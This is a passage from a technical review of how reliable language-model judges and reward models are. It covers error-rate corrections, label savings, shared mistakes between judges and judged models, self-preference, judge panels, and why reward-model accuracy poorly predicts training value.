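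Ameur and colleagues also simulated four agents. When the agents shared one correction, their estimated success rates were off by up to 24.5 points, and none of the 250 runs ranked all four correctly. When people labelled a random sample of each agent's records, the average error for every agent stayed below 0.3 points. Asking the judge several times and taking the majority answer can increase the error as well as reduce it.

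### When only limits on the error rates are known

A developer without labels for a new model may still be willing to assume a range for the judge's TNR. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) notes that limits on a judge's error rates imply limits on the true share of correct answers, and that the limits on the error rates must come from outside calibration.

The resulting range can be very wide. Suppose the developer knows that TPR is 0.9 for both example models, but only that each TNR is between 0.3 and 0.7. B's 80% acceptance rate is then compatible with a true share anywhere from 50% to 83%, and A's 66% with anything from 0% to 60%. Because the ranges overlap between 50% and 60%, the developer can't tell from the verdicts which model is better.

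Ameur and colleagues give a similar example for agents, in which 20% of an agent's records are of a kind the calibration set doesn't cover. The agent's success rate could then be anywhere from 44.5% to 64.5%. The true rate was 52.5%. Assuming that the judge's known error rates also applied to the uncovered records gave an estimate of 43.1%, which is outside the possible range. They recommend including these ranges in the ranking, so that a model might be reported as "first to third" instead of second.

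Limits on a judge's error rates are more useful when they supplement labels from the same model. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) combine a small labelled sample with many judge verdicts on unlabelled examples. They use the labels to set a plausible range for each of the judge's error rates, then find the failure rate and error rates within those ranges that best fit all the data. This reduced the mean squared error of the failure-rate estimate by up to about 9% compared with methods such as PPI++. Setting separate ranges according to the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

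Shen and colleagues also analysed what happens when a developer fixes the error rates at slightly wrong values. This makes the estimate less noisy but biased. In a small sample, the reduction in noise can outweigh the bias. But more data does not remove the bias, so with enough data the method without fixed rates is better.

*Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the same relation between true and reported rates to test whether a model fails too often. It converts the highest acceptable failure rate into a threshold for the judge's reported failure rate. This, too, requires a small labelled sample to estimate the judge's error rates.

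### How many human labels a judge can save

Correcting a judge's verdicts with human labels of each model's outputs gives an unbiased estimate of the model's performance, but the judge is useful only if it reduces how many labels are needed. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the judged model, even unlimited verdicts can at most halve the number of human labels needed.

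The theorem makes several assumptions:

- Every answer is either right or wrong, and the judge gives one of two verdicts.
- People label a random sample of the judged model's answers.
- The estimate must be unbiased, and the method uses only the labels and verdicts, not the content of the questions.
- The judge's verdicts match the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the judged model answers correctly.

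Let *ρ* be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth across the model's answers. Dorner and colleagues first prove that verdicts can multiply the value of the labels by at most 1 / (1 − *ρ*²). They then prove that *ρ*² can't exceed one half when the last assumption holds, which gives the factor of two.

For example, a model might answer 95 of 100 questions correctly. A judge that accepts every answer agrees with the truth 95% of the time but provides no information. A much better judge might reject all five wrong answers but also five correct ones. Its agreement is still 95%, and only half of its rejections are right. Its *ρ*² is 0.47, and 100 labels used with this judge are as informative as about 190 labels without it. If the judge rejects only half of the wrong answers and the same number of correct ones, agreement is again 95%, but the 100 labels are as informative as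 about 129.

Even a judge that is more accurate than the judged model may save few labels. In the earlier example, the judge's verdicts are correct for 82% of A's answers and 60% of B's, while the models are right 60% and 50% of the time, so the limit of two doesn't apply. Yet 100 labels combined with the judge's verdicts are worth only about 163 labels alone for A and 107 for B. The judge accepts so many of B's wrong answers that its verdicts on B hardly help.

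Dorner and colleagues checked the limit on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and on MT-Bench. With yes-or-no verdicts, the factor exceeded two only when leading models of the time judged the far weaker Llama-2-7B. Replacing the verdicts with Llama-3.1-405B's probabilities for each answer raised the factor to slightly above two for Llama-3-70B, but not for models close to or above the judge's level.

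A stronger judge can raise the limit on how much a judge increases the value of labels. For PPI, Dorner and colleagues show that a judge making half as many mistakes as the judged model could multiply that value by up to four. Such a judge is possible when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, when a developer has plenty of data to train a specialised judge, or when the judged model is weak. The limit is most restrictive for a new frontier model, because no better model may be available to judge it.

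A high agreement rate doesn't guarantee a correct ranking. If a judge's verdicts match the truth for 90% of each model's answers, its errors could still raise one model's score by 10 points and lower the other's by 10. Without further assumptions, the developer can be sure of the order only if the models' true scores differ by more than 20 points.

### Labels for each judged model

A developer who wants to know a judge's TNR for a particular model has to label enough of that model's wrong answers. For a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus five points, the usual approximation is

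number of wrong answers = 1.96² × TNR × (1 − TNR) / 0.05².

This comes to 323 wrong answers if the TNR is 0.7 or 0.3, and 385 if it is 0.5, the worst case. The developer has to find them in a random sample, because picking answers the judge already rejected would overstate the TNR. If the TNR is 0.3, finding 323 wrong answers takes about 650 labels when the model is right half the time and about 6,500 when it is right 95% of the time. Fiedler's biology calibration set had 239 questions, and the estimate of Mistral Large's TNR on Gemma's answers ranged from 0.21 to 0.49.

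An estimate of the judge's true negative rate (TNR) that is accurate to within five points can still be too imprecise for the correction. With a TNR between 0.65 and 0.75, model A's corrected score is between 56% and 63%. Model B's ranges more widely, from 33% to 60% with a TNR between 0.25 and 0.35, because the formula divides by a much smaller number.

Labelling 385 random answers is enough to measure any model's accuracy to within five points without a judge. A developer who only needs the accuracy is therefore better off using the labels to measure it directly, and using PPI to add whatever precision the judge can provide. Ameur and colleagues suggest labelling more of the answers whose correctness is hardest to predict, then weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling. Knowing the TNR is more useful when the judge will filter a model's answers or train the model, because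 the harm then comes from the wrong answers the judge accepts.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise recommends calibrating every pair of judge and judged model. Replacing the judge requires no new labels, because the new judge can evaluate answers that people have already labelled. A new judged model produces new answers, which people must label.

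## Judges that make the same mistakes as the models they judge

A judge's error rates vary across the models it judges, partly because some pairs of models make the same mistakes. If a judge would have given the same wrong answer as the model it is judging, it will probably accept that answer, however capable it is in general.

### How a better solver can be a worse judge

Suppose a judge solves each problem itself and accepts an answer only if it matches its own, as Zhou and colleagues' verifiers tended to do. When the solver is wrong,

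chance of accepting the wrong answer = chance that the judge is also wrong × chance that it has the same wrong answer.

This is only approximate, because real judges also read the solver's reasoning. But both chances concern only the problems this solver got wrong, and the judge's overall accuracy is a poor measure of how it does on those problems.

In the invented example below, a solver answers 1,000 five-option questions and gets 200 wrong. One judge resembles the solver, perhaps because the same developer trained both. The other is less similar and solves fewer questions.

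| | Similar judge | Different judge |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the judge solves | 820 | 700 |
| Judge also wrong, out of the solver's 200 errors | 120 (60%) | 90 (45%) |
| Same wrong answer, when both are wrong | 84 (70%) | 27 (30%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 42% | 13.5% |
| Correct answers accepted | 92.5% | 73.8% |
| Balanced accuracy | 75% | 80% |
| Share of accepted answers that are correct | 90% | 96% |

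The judge that solves more questions accepts three times as many of this solver's errors. However, the different judge rejects more correct answers, 210 compared with 60 for the similar judge.

### Measuring shared mistakes

Plain agreement is a poor measure of similarity because it rises with accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions even if their mistakes are independent. Two models that are each right half the time will both be right on only 25%. An older measure, error consistency, corrects for accuracy but counts any two wrong answers as agreement, even when the answers differ.

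Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, introduced a measure that avoids both problems, chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA):

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

It uses the probability that each model gives to each option of a multiple-choice question. Observed agreement is the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each drew one at random according to its probabilities, averaged over all questions. Chance agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach:

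chance agreement = *p*₁ × *p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) / (*k* − 1),

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the right option, and *k* is the number of options. (If *k* varies, the formula uses the average of 1/(*k* − 1).) A CAPA of 0 means that the models agree no more than unrelated models would, and values near 1 mean that they nearly always answer alike.

Goel and colleagues give an example with two questions and two options, A and B. The right answers are A and then B.

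| | Question 1 (A is right) | Question 2 (B is right) |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1's probability for A | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Model 2's probability for A | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Chance of picking the same option | 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66 | 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56 |

Both models favour A both times, so plain agreement is 100%. Observed agreement, the average of 0.66 and 0.56, is 0.61. Each model gives the right option an average probability of 0.55, so chance agreement is 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505. CAPA is therefore 0.105 / 0.495, or 0.21. In the earlier example with 1,000 questions, if each model is certain of its answers, CAPA is 0.47 for the similar judge and 0.10 for the different one.

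### Higher scores for similar models

Goel and colleagues then tested whether judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves. They used nine open judges with 7 to 72 billion parameters and up to 39 judged models. Each judged model answered 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions twice, once as multiple choice and once as free text. They used the multiple-choice answers to compute each model's accuracy and its CAPA with each judge. The judges marked the free-text answers correct or incorrect without seeing a reference answer, and a model's score from each judge was the share of its answers marked correct.

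Scores rose with similarity for all nine judges, but accurate models also tend to be more similar to capable judges. The correlation between similarity and score was still statistically significant for every judge after the researchers controlled for the judged model's accuracy. It ranged from 0.35 for Llama-3.3-70B to 0.65 for Llama-3.1-8B.

The table shows how many percentage points a model's score changes in their regressions when one quantity rises and the other stays the same.

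| Judges | 10 points more accuracy | 0.1 more CAPA |
|---|---|---|
| Five with 7 to 27 billion parameters | +4.3 to +6.9 | +5.9 to +11.5 |
| Four with 32 to 72 billion parameters | +8.6 to +10.4 | +4.1 to +6.1 |

Larger judges' scores followed accuracy more closely and similarity less. But similarity still had an effect, which for Qwen2.5-72B was 4.7 points (95% confidence interval about 1.3 to 8.2).

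The control for accuracy is imperfect because it uses multiple-choice results, while the judges marked free-text answers. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 models did unusually well in free text compared with their multiple-choice results. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model led by 51% to 41% in multiple choice. This suggests favouritism, but some of the extra credit may have been deserved, both here and in the regressions.

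The study also can't show that similarity causes the higher scores. Goel and colleagues note that this would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable.

Similarity also mattered in training. In 12 pairs of models, a small model labelled examples and a larger one learned from the labels. Averaged over 15 language tasks, the larger model's accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the small model's own 79.2%. The larger model gained more on tasks where the two made different mistakes. The correlation between their similarity, measured by CAPA, and the gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy.

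### More capable models share more mistakes

If models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, an independent judge for a frontier model will be hard to find. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models on MMLU-Pro and Big-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and used CAPA, a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are, to compare each model with models from other developers in its group. Average CAPA rose with accuracy on both benchmarks and in all 14 MMLU-Pro subjects.

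The rise was steeper among models trained to follow instructions, perhaps because developers use similar data for that training. Falcon3-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which come from different developers, had a CAPA of 0.04 before instruction training and 0.17 after.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* supports the trend using a simpler measure: how often two models choose the same option when both are wrong. They did so more often when the models were accurate, or shared a developer or base architecture. But the paper also notes that some wrong options are closer to the truth than others. Weak models may spread their errors over all the options, while strong models choose only the most plausible wrong ones, so shared errors needn't come from shared training. The trend also depends somewhat on the measure, as Goel and colleagues found no clear rise in similarity when they compared the models'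 probabilities directly, without adjusting for accuracy.

All 130 models date from early 2025 or before, and neither study shows how similar the leading models of late 2026 are.

### Deserved and harmful self-preference

A judge is most similar to the model it judges when it judges its own output. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), found that the better a model could recognise its own text, the more it favoured that text. They used news summaries, which have no answer key, so it is hard to tell whether a model chose its own summary out of bias or because that summary was better.

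Questions with right answers make it possible to check whether a judge's preference for its own answer is deserved. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen and colleagues had 11 judges compare their own answers with those of seven other models in mathematics, factual knowledge and programming. They focused on pairs in which exactly one answer was right, where a judge's preference for its own answer is deserved if that answer is right and harmful if it is wrong.

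When strong judges preferred their own answers, those answers were usually correct. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B picked the right answer in 92% of pairs that compared its own answer with another model's. When it chose its own answer, that answer was right about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other model's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time.

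These figures are compatible because Qwen2.5-72B was rarely the model that was wrong. The 86% is also less reliable than it looks because it gives equal weight to all seven opponents, including five weaker models that would seldom have been right where Qwen2.5-72B was wrong. The rate was 100% against those five, 53% against GPT-4o and 50% against Mistral-Small.

A judge may also choose its own wrong answer because it can't solve the problem. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge chooses that one just as often, it isn't favouring itself. They applied this control to the experiments of Chen and colleagues and three other studies, covering 37,448 comparisons. About 90% of the apparent self-preference remained after the replacement,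 so only about 10% was specific to the judge's own answers.

The remaining bias was concentrated in certain judges, including the larger Qwen models. The table shows results on MATH500. The last column is how much more probability, in percentage points, a judge gave to its own wrong answer than to another model's.

| Judge | Picks the right answer (Chen) | Keeps its own wrong answer (Chen) | Extra for its own (Roytburg) |
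|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 54% | 58% | −1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83% | 57% | +9.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 74% | 60% | −2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 91% | 71% | +12.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 92% | 86% | +20.0 |

The two largest judges were the most accurate and also favoured their own errors most. The last column is based on few questions (only 20 for Qwen2.5-72B) because strong models make few errors. None of the four Llama judges favoured its own errors on this benchmark, though Llama-3.3-70B did so by 23 points on MMLU.

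If the control shows that a judge chooses another model's wrong answers as readily as its own, self-preference doesn't explain the errors, but the developer still gets wrong judgments. Leaving the judge's own model out of a ranking removes self-preference but not the larger problem that the judge also chooses other models' wrong answers.

### Reasoning before the verdict

Chen and colleagues found that judges kept fewer of their own wrong answers when they reasoned before giving a verdict. They compared models that gave one-word verdicts, models that first reasoned step by step, and versions of the models that DeepSeek had trained to reason at length. The table shows how often each judge kept its own wrong answer on MATH500.

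| Judge | One-word verdict | Step-by-step reasoning | Long-reasoning version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30% | 23% | 15% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 34% | 21% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57% | 19% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 60% | 27% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71% | 56% | 35% |

Step-by-step reasoning helped every judge here, but Qwen2.5-32B still kept more than half of its errors. The long-reasoning versions are different models that judged their own answers, so they faced a different set of errors. Reasoning helped less on MMLU, where Llama-3.1-8B's rate fell only from 48% to 41%, perhaps because reasoning can't supply a missing fact.

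Roytburg and colleagues repeated the comparison of one-word and step-by-step verdicts, adding their control, and got inconsistent results. Some Qwen judges favoured their own answers more after reasoning. Reasoning may mainly help a judge recognise wrong answers, whether or not the judge wrote them, which would fit both studies. This would be useful even if any favouritism remained.

### How many independent votes a panel provides

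A panel of judges can outvote one judge's mistake, but only if most of the others don't share it. A standard formula from survey statistics estimates how many independent judges a panel is worth:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*),

where *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges. The formula gives 10 / 2.89, or about 3.5 votes, which matches their estimate. Adding more judges of the same kind brings the total closer to 1/*r*, here 4.8, but never past it.

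Ignoring errors that judges share makes rankings look more certain than they are. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, one system appeared significantly better than another only if the analysis treated the judges as independent.

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested a much larger panel, with 32 models from ten developers, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K3. The judges labelled 1,000 items in each of three language tasks. In MNLI and SNLI, they decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In αNLI, they chose the better of two explanations for what happened between two events. Each item also had labels from 100 people.

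The answer to the title's question depends on what one measures.

| Value of the 32 judges | MNLI | SNLI | αNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes, counting errors against the most common human label | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| People needed to match the human split equally well | 2.3 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| The same, with unlimited similar judges | 2.4 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| People whose labels would differ in equally varied ways | 4.2 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

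The second row shows how closely the panel's votes match the split among people. If 60 of the 100 people choose one label, 30 another and 10 the third, the panel's votes should split in about the same way. The 32 judges matched people's split about as closely as two to four randomly picked people would. The third row extrapolates to more judges, assuming that new ones resemble the current ones, and shows almost no benefit from adding them.

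About two effective votes implies an average error correlation of 0.43 to 0.49, far above the 0.21 that Hossain and colleagues found. The choice of items may explain part of the difference, because Li and colleagues deliberately included many on which people disagree and counted a judge as wrong if it chose a reasonable minority label. The judges also gave only a label, without written reasoning. They were labelling sentences, not marking other models' answers, so the study doesn't measure whether a panel shares the mistakes of a model it judges.

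### When a different judge adds information

Li and colleagues also looked for better panels of five or seven judges, using these three tasks and a fourth on toxic comments. They started with the most accurate individual judges and replaced at most two. In all eight cases, they found a panel that was more accurate and made more varied errors. When they chose the replacements for variety, accuracy still rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, and the variety measure rose by 25% to 56%. They removed judges ranked between first and sixth in individual accuracy and added judges ranked between 15th and 32nd. A weaker judge can therefore contribute more than another strong one that repeats the panel's errors. But they chose and tested the panels on the same items, so the gains would probably be smaller on new ones.

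Picking judges from different developers doesn't guarantee that they will make different errors. In Li and colleagues' tests, the benefit of mixing model families varied by task. In Goel and colleagues' data, the instruction-trained Falcon3-7B was more similar to Llama-3.1-8B (CAPA 0.17) than to Falcon Mamba (CAPA 0.11), which has a different architecture but comes from the same developer as Falcon3-7B.

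Even a different kind of judge may repeat the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language-model judges with two products called decision models. The two kinds of judge made correlated errors, and the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Some of these shared errors may reflect unstated conventions in the human labels, which every judge would miss, and the study couldn't distinguish them from errors caused by shared flaws in the judges.

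Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure the judges' accuracy and shared errors, and to choose the voting method. As with a single judge, the examples should include wrong answers from the model being judged.

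## Benchmark accuracy and usefulness for selecting answers or training a model

Developers can rarely train a policy with every available reward model to see which works best, so they usually pick one that scores well on a benchmark. Most benchmarks measure accuracy, meaning how often the reward model ranks a better answer above a worse one. Accuracy is a good guide to how well a reward model selects answers, but a much poorer guide to how well it trains a policy.

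### Selecting one answer from sixteen

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 1,865 prompts in six domains, including factuality, mathematics and safety. In five of the domains, the reward model scores four answers to each prompt, only one of which is acceptable, so random guessing earns 25%. The sixth domain has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. The reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the gap between any two right answers, such as red and green.

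To test whether these benchmark scores predict best-of-N results, the researchers had one model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, write 16 answers to each question from seven tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. Each of 113 reward models then picked the answer it scored highest. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and its results on the seven tests was 0.87.

This is strong evidence for choosing by accuracy, though only with one fairly weak solver. Malik and colleagues also tried stronger solvers, but so many of those solvers' 16 answers were right that we can learn little about the reward models from the test. The 113 reward models also varied widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to get than it would be among the best few.

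Larger reward models scored higher on the benchmark when they were trained the same way. Those built from Llama-3.1 Instruct scored 72.8% with 8 billion parameters and 76.1% with 70 billion. But how a model was trained could matter more than its size. An 8-billion-parameter reward model from Skywork led the published ranking with 84.1%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 79.5%.

Accuracy is a suitable measure for best-of-N because selection uses only the order of the scores. An answer that scores 0.51 beats one that scores 0.50, and a larger gap would not change the choice. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that no reward model can do better at best-of-N than one that orders all answers correctly.

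### Search and revision

A judge can also guide a model while it is still writing, or suggest changes afterwards. The JETTS benchmark (2025) tested how well judges with 7 to 70 billion parameters rerank finished answers, guide step-by-step search and write critiques for revision. The judges were about as good at reranking as reward models that score finished answers. In search, they did worse than reward models trained to score individual steps, and their critiques did little to improve the answers.

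Later results are more favourable. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two open judges, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, on open-ended questions in medicine and science. Each question had a rubric listing the criteria a good answer should meet. A stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the final answers.

Best-of-N selection beat a single answer in all 32 comparisons, and the average gain rose from 7.8 points with 4 answers to 17.2 with 40. One round of revision helped in all eight comparisons, by 1.1 to 22.8 points. In step-by-step search, the solver wrote several continuations at a time and the judge kept the most promising ones. This search beat a single unguided answer in 17 of 24 comparisons, but it made Llama-3.1-8B's science answers worse with both judges at every search size.

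Qwen3-30B, the larger judge, improved the answers more than GPT-OSS-20B in every matched comparison of search and revision. In both tests, the judge had the question's rubric but the solver did not. Some of the gain therefore came from the judge's access to the grading criteria, which may partly explain why revision worked better here than in JETTS.

### Training with the same reward models

Malik and colleagues next used 17 of their reward models to train policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method. The starting policy was again Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests.

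Developers normally build a reward model by training an existing language model to output a score. The researchers built twelve of the 17 reward models from Tulu models and trained them on the same prompts that they would use to train the policy. They deliberately made three of these twelve bad by reversing preferences in the training data. Another two came from Tulu models but were trained on different prompts, and the last three came from Llama-3.1-8B Instruct.

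| Reward models | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 result | Policy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu, same prompts (9) | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu, same prompts, deliberately bad (3) | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Tulu, different prompts (2) | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama Instruct (3) | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The three Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at selecting answers, but they barely improved the policy. One of them scored 72.9 on the benchmark but produced a policy that scored 54.5, lower than the 56.4 reached with a deliberately bad reward model that scored 42.0 on the benchmark. The nine good Tulu-based reward models differed by up to 19 points on the benchmark, but the policies trained with them differed by at most 1.2 points, and the reward model with the second-lowest benchmark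 score of the nine produced the best policy.

Among the 14 reward models other than the three bad ones, benchmark score has a correlation of 0.66 with the best-of-16 result and −0.72 with the trained policy's performance. The same accuracy figure can therefore predict how well a reward model selects answers but mislead about how well it trains a policy. This doesn't mean that accuracy generally harms training, because the negative correlation depends on which reward models the researchers included.

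Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model should share its lineage with the policy. Tulu and Llama Instruct both started from the same pretrained model, Llama 3.1 8B, so their lineages differ only in later training. One of the three Llama-based reward models was trained on exactly the same data as several Tulu-based ones, so the data can't explain its poor result. Loosening the penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point didn't eliminate the gap either.

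The experiment covers only one policy and three reward models from the other lineage, all with 8 billion parameters. The researchers advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model instead of downloading the reward model.

In 2024, *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* reported that moderately accurate reward models trained better language models than highly accurate ones did. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, published the same year, Wen and colleagues found only a weak positive relation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the language model trained with it.

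### Why a correct order can teach slowly

One reason why accuracy can mislead is that it ignores how far apart the scores are. Suppose a policy gives only two answers to a question, the right one with probability *p* and the wrong one with probability 1 − *p*. An adjustable number *θ* sets this probability through the standard formula *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*θ*)). If the reward model gives the right answer a reward of *r*₁ and the wrong one *r*₀, the policy's average reward is *p* × *r*₁ + (1 − *p*) × *r*₀. Training changes *θ* in proportion to the gradient, which is how steeply this average rises as *θ* increases:

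gradient = *p*(1 − *p*) × (*r*₁ − *r*₀).

The reward model is perfectly accurate whenever *r*₁ is larger than *r*₀, but the speed of learning depends on the size of the difference and on *p*. The table shows how long the policy takes to give the right answer 90% of the time if it follows the gradient in very small steps. The unit of time is arbitrary.

| Rewards for right and wrong | Right answers at the start | Gradient at the start | Time to reach 90% |
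|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 13 |
| 0.51 and 0.50 | 50% | 0.0025 | 1,328 |
| 1 and 0 | 1% | 0.0099 | 121 |

In the second row, the order is still perfect, but learning takes 100 times as long. In the third row, the rewards are as clear as in the first, but the policy rarely gives the right answer, so it seldom earns the higher reward.

Razin and colleagues capture both effects with a quantity they call reward variance. It is the average squared distance between an answer's reward and the policy's average reward, over the answers the policy would actually write:

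reward variance = average of (reward − average reward)².

With two possible answers, the variance of the reward equals *p*(1 − *p*) × (*r*₁ − *r*₀)², where *p* is the policy's probability of giving one of the answers and *r*₁ and *r*₀ are their rewards. This variance depends on both the policy and the reward model, whereas a benchmark measures the reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of answers that other models wrote.

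Their first theorem sets a minimum training time. Let *t* be the time until the policy's average true reward has risen by a chosen amount, and let *V* be the reward variance for the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. Then

*t* ≥ *C* × *V*^(−1/3).

The factor *C* depends on the chosen amount, the length of the answers, the penalty for moving away from the starting policy, and how much the network's outputs change when its weights change. If the other quantities stay the same, reducing *V* by a factor of 1,000 raises the minimum time tenfold. The actual time can rise by more. In the table, the second reward model's variance is 10,000 times smaller than the first's, which raises the theorem's minimum about 22-fold, but the actual time rises 100-fold.

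The second theorem shows that accuracy doesn't determine speed. For any starting policy, a perfectly accurate reward model can make *t* arbitrarily long if it gives all the likely answers nearly the same reward. Another reward model can be wrong about almost every pair and still train the policy quickly. It gives one very good answer a high reward and ranks the rest in the wrong order. With *n* possible answers, it is right on at most 2/*n* of the pairs, yet *t* is at most a constant divided by the starting probability of that good answer. Razin and colleagues extend this result to almost any two levels of accuracy, so an accurate reward model can also be the faster one.

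According to the third theorem, the best reward model depends on the policy. Suppose one reward model gives a high reward only to the first of two very good answers, and another only to the second. A policy that often writes the first answer learns quickly from the first reward model but arbitrarily slowly from the second, because it almost never writes the second answer. The opposite is true for a policy that often writes the second answer, even if the two policies are equally good at the start.

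All three theorems assume that training follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps. The second and third also assume a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every possible answer. The theorems prove that such cases exist, but experiments are needed to measure how often real reward models resemble them.

### Flat rewards in practice

Razin and colleagues trained a policy based on Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, with six reward models. Because human ratings were too expensive, they treated the scores of another reward model, ArmoRM, as the truth. Five of the reward models ordered 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own answers correctly. The sixth was ArmoRM with its rewards multiplied by 0.001 on half of the prompts, so it ordered every pair correctly but gave nearly equal rewards to different answers to the same prompt on that half.

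The perfectly accurate reward model raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate ones. In the first two rounds of training, using an imperfect reward model even worked better than training directly on ArmoRM's unaltered scores, which had a lower variance than those of any of the five reward models. Accuracy still mattered, because with longer training the imperfect reward models' gains levelled off sooner and could reverse.

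In the main experiment, the correlation between reward variance and the gain in true reward after one round was 0.83. In repeats with the smaller Pythia-1B, it was only 0.26 to 0.41. The average of variance and accuracy correlated more strongly with the gain, at 0.94 in the main experiment and 0.29 to 0.89 in the repeats. Each figure comes from only six reward models, one of which the researchers had deliberately modified to lower its reward variance.

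These flat-reward experiments used RLOO, which compares each answer's reward with the average of the others but doesn't rescale the difference. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so rewards of 0.51 and 0.50 change the policy as much as rewards of 1 and 0. This division would also cancel the factor of 0.001, which is the same for every answer to a prompt. The experiments therefore don't show that a flat but perfectly accurate reward model would slow GRPO down.

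GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of attempts, which can't help when the policy almost never writes the good answer. If the chance is 1% per attempt, only about one in 13 groups of eight attempts will contain it, and in the other groups all the rewards are the same. The division can also magnify meaningless differences between nearly equal rewards. Razin and colleagues raise a similar concern that multiplying all rewards by a constant amplifies noise in the estimated gradient, though doing so didn't change the results in their early experiments.

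They also tested whether the best reward model depends on the policy, using four public reward models and six small policies. The table shows the gain in true reward, with the best result for each policy in bold. The column headings give each reward model's score on the original RewardBench, which is easier than RewardBench 2.

| Starting policy | GRM-Llama-3B (90.9) | GRM-Gemma-2B (88.4) | RM-Tulu-8B (74.5) | RM-Gemma-2B (65.4) |
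|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.148 | **0.176** | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuned | 0.278 | 0.280 | **0.320** | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-1B Instruct | **0.124** | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Pythia-2.8B | **0.167** | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, fine-tuned | **0.272** | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-3B Instruct | **0.099** | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

The best reward model varied by policy, and the largest, with 8 billion parameters, was best for only one. But the reward model with the highest benchmark score was best for four of the six policies, including all three larger ones, so the benchmark was still useful. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every policy but the lowest gain for four of them. It was the least accurate on the policies' own answers, and a wide spread of rewards doesn't help if the higher rewards go to worse answers.

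Razin and colleagues repeated the test with GRPO on the three smallest policies. For Pythia-1B, the reward model with the lowest variance, GRM-Gemma-2B, gave the largest gain, 0.131 compared with 0.067 to 0.101 for the others. For the fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, the four gains were too close to tell apart. Reward variance alone is therefore no better than accuracy alone for choosing a reward model.

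Flat rewards might explain the poor results of the Llama-based reward models in Malik and colleagues' experiment. Those reward models were the best at choosing among Tulu's 16 attempts, so they could recognise its good answers, but their scores may have been too close together to train it quickly. Another possible explanation is that Tulu soon began to write answers that they scored wrongly. Malik and colleagues didn't measure the spread of the rewards, so their results don't show which explanation is right.

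### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

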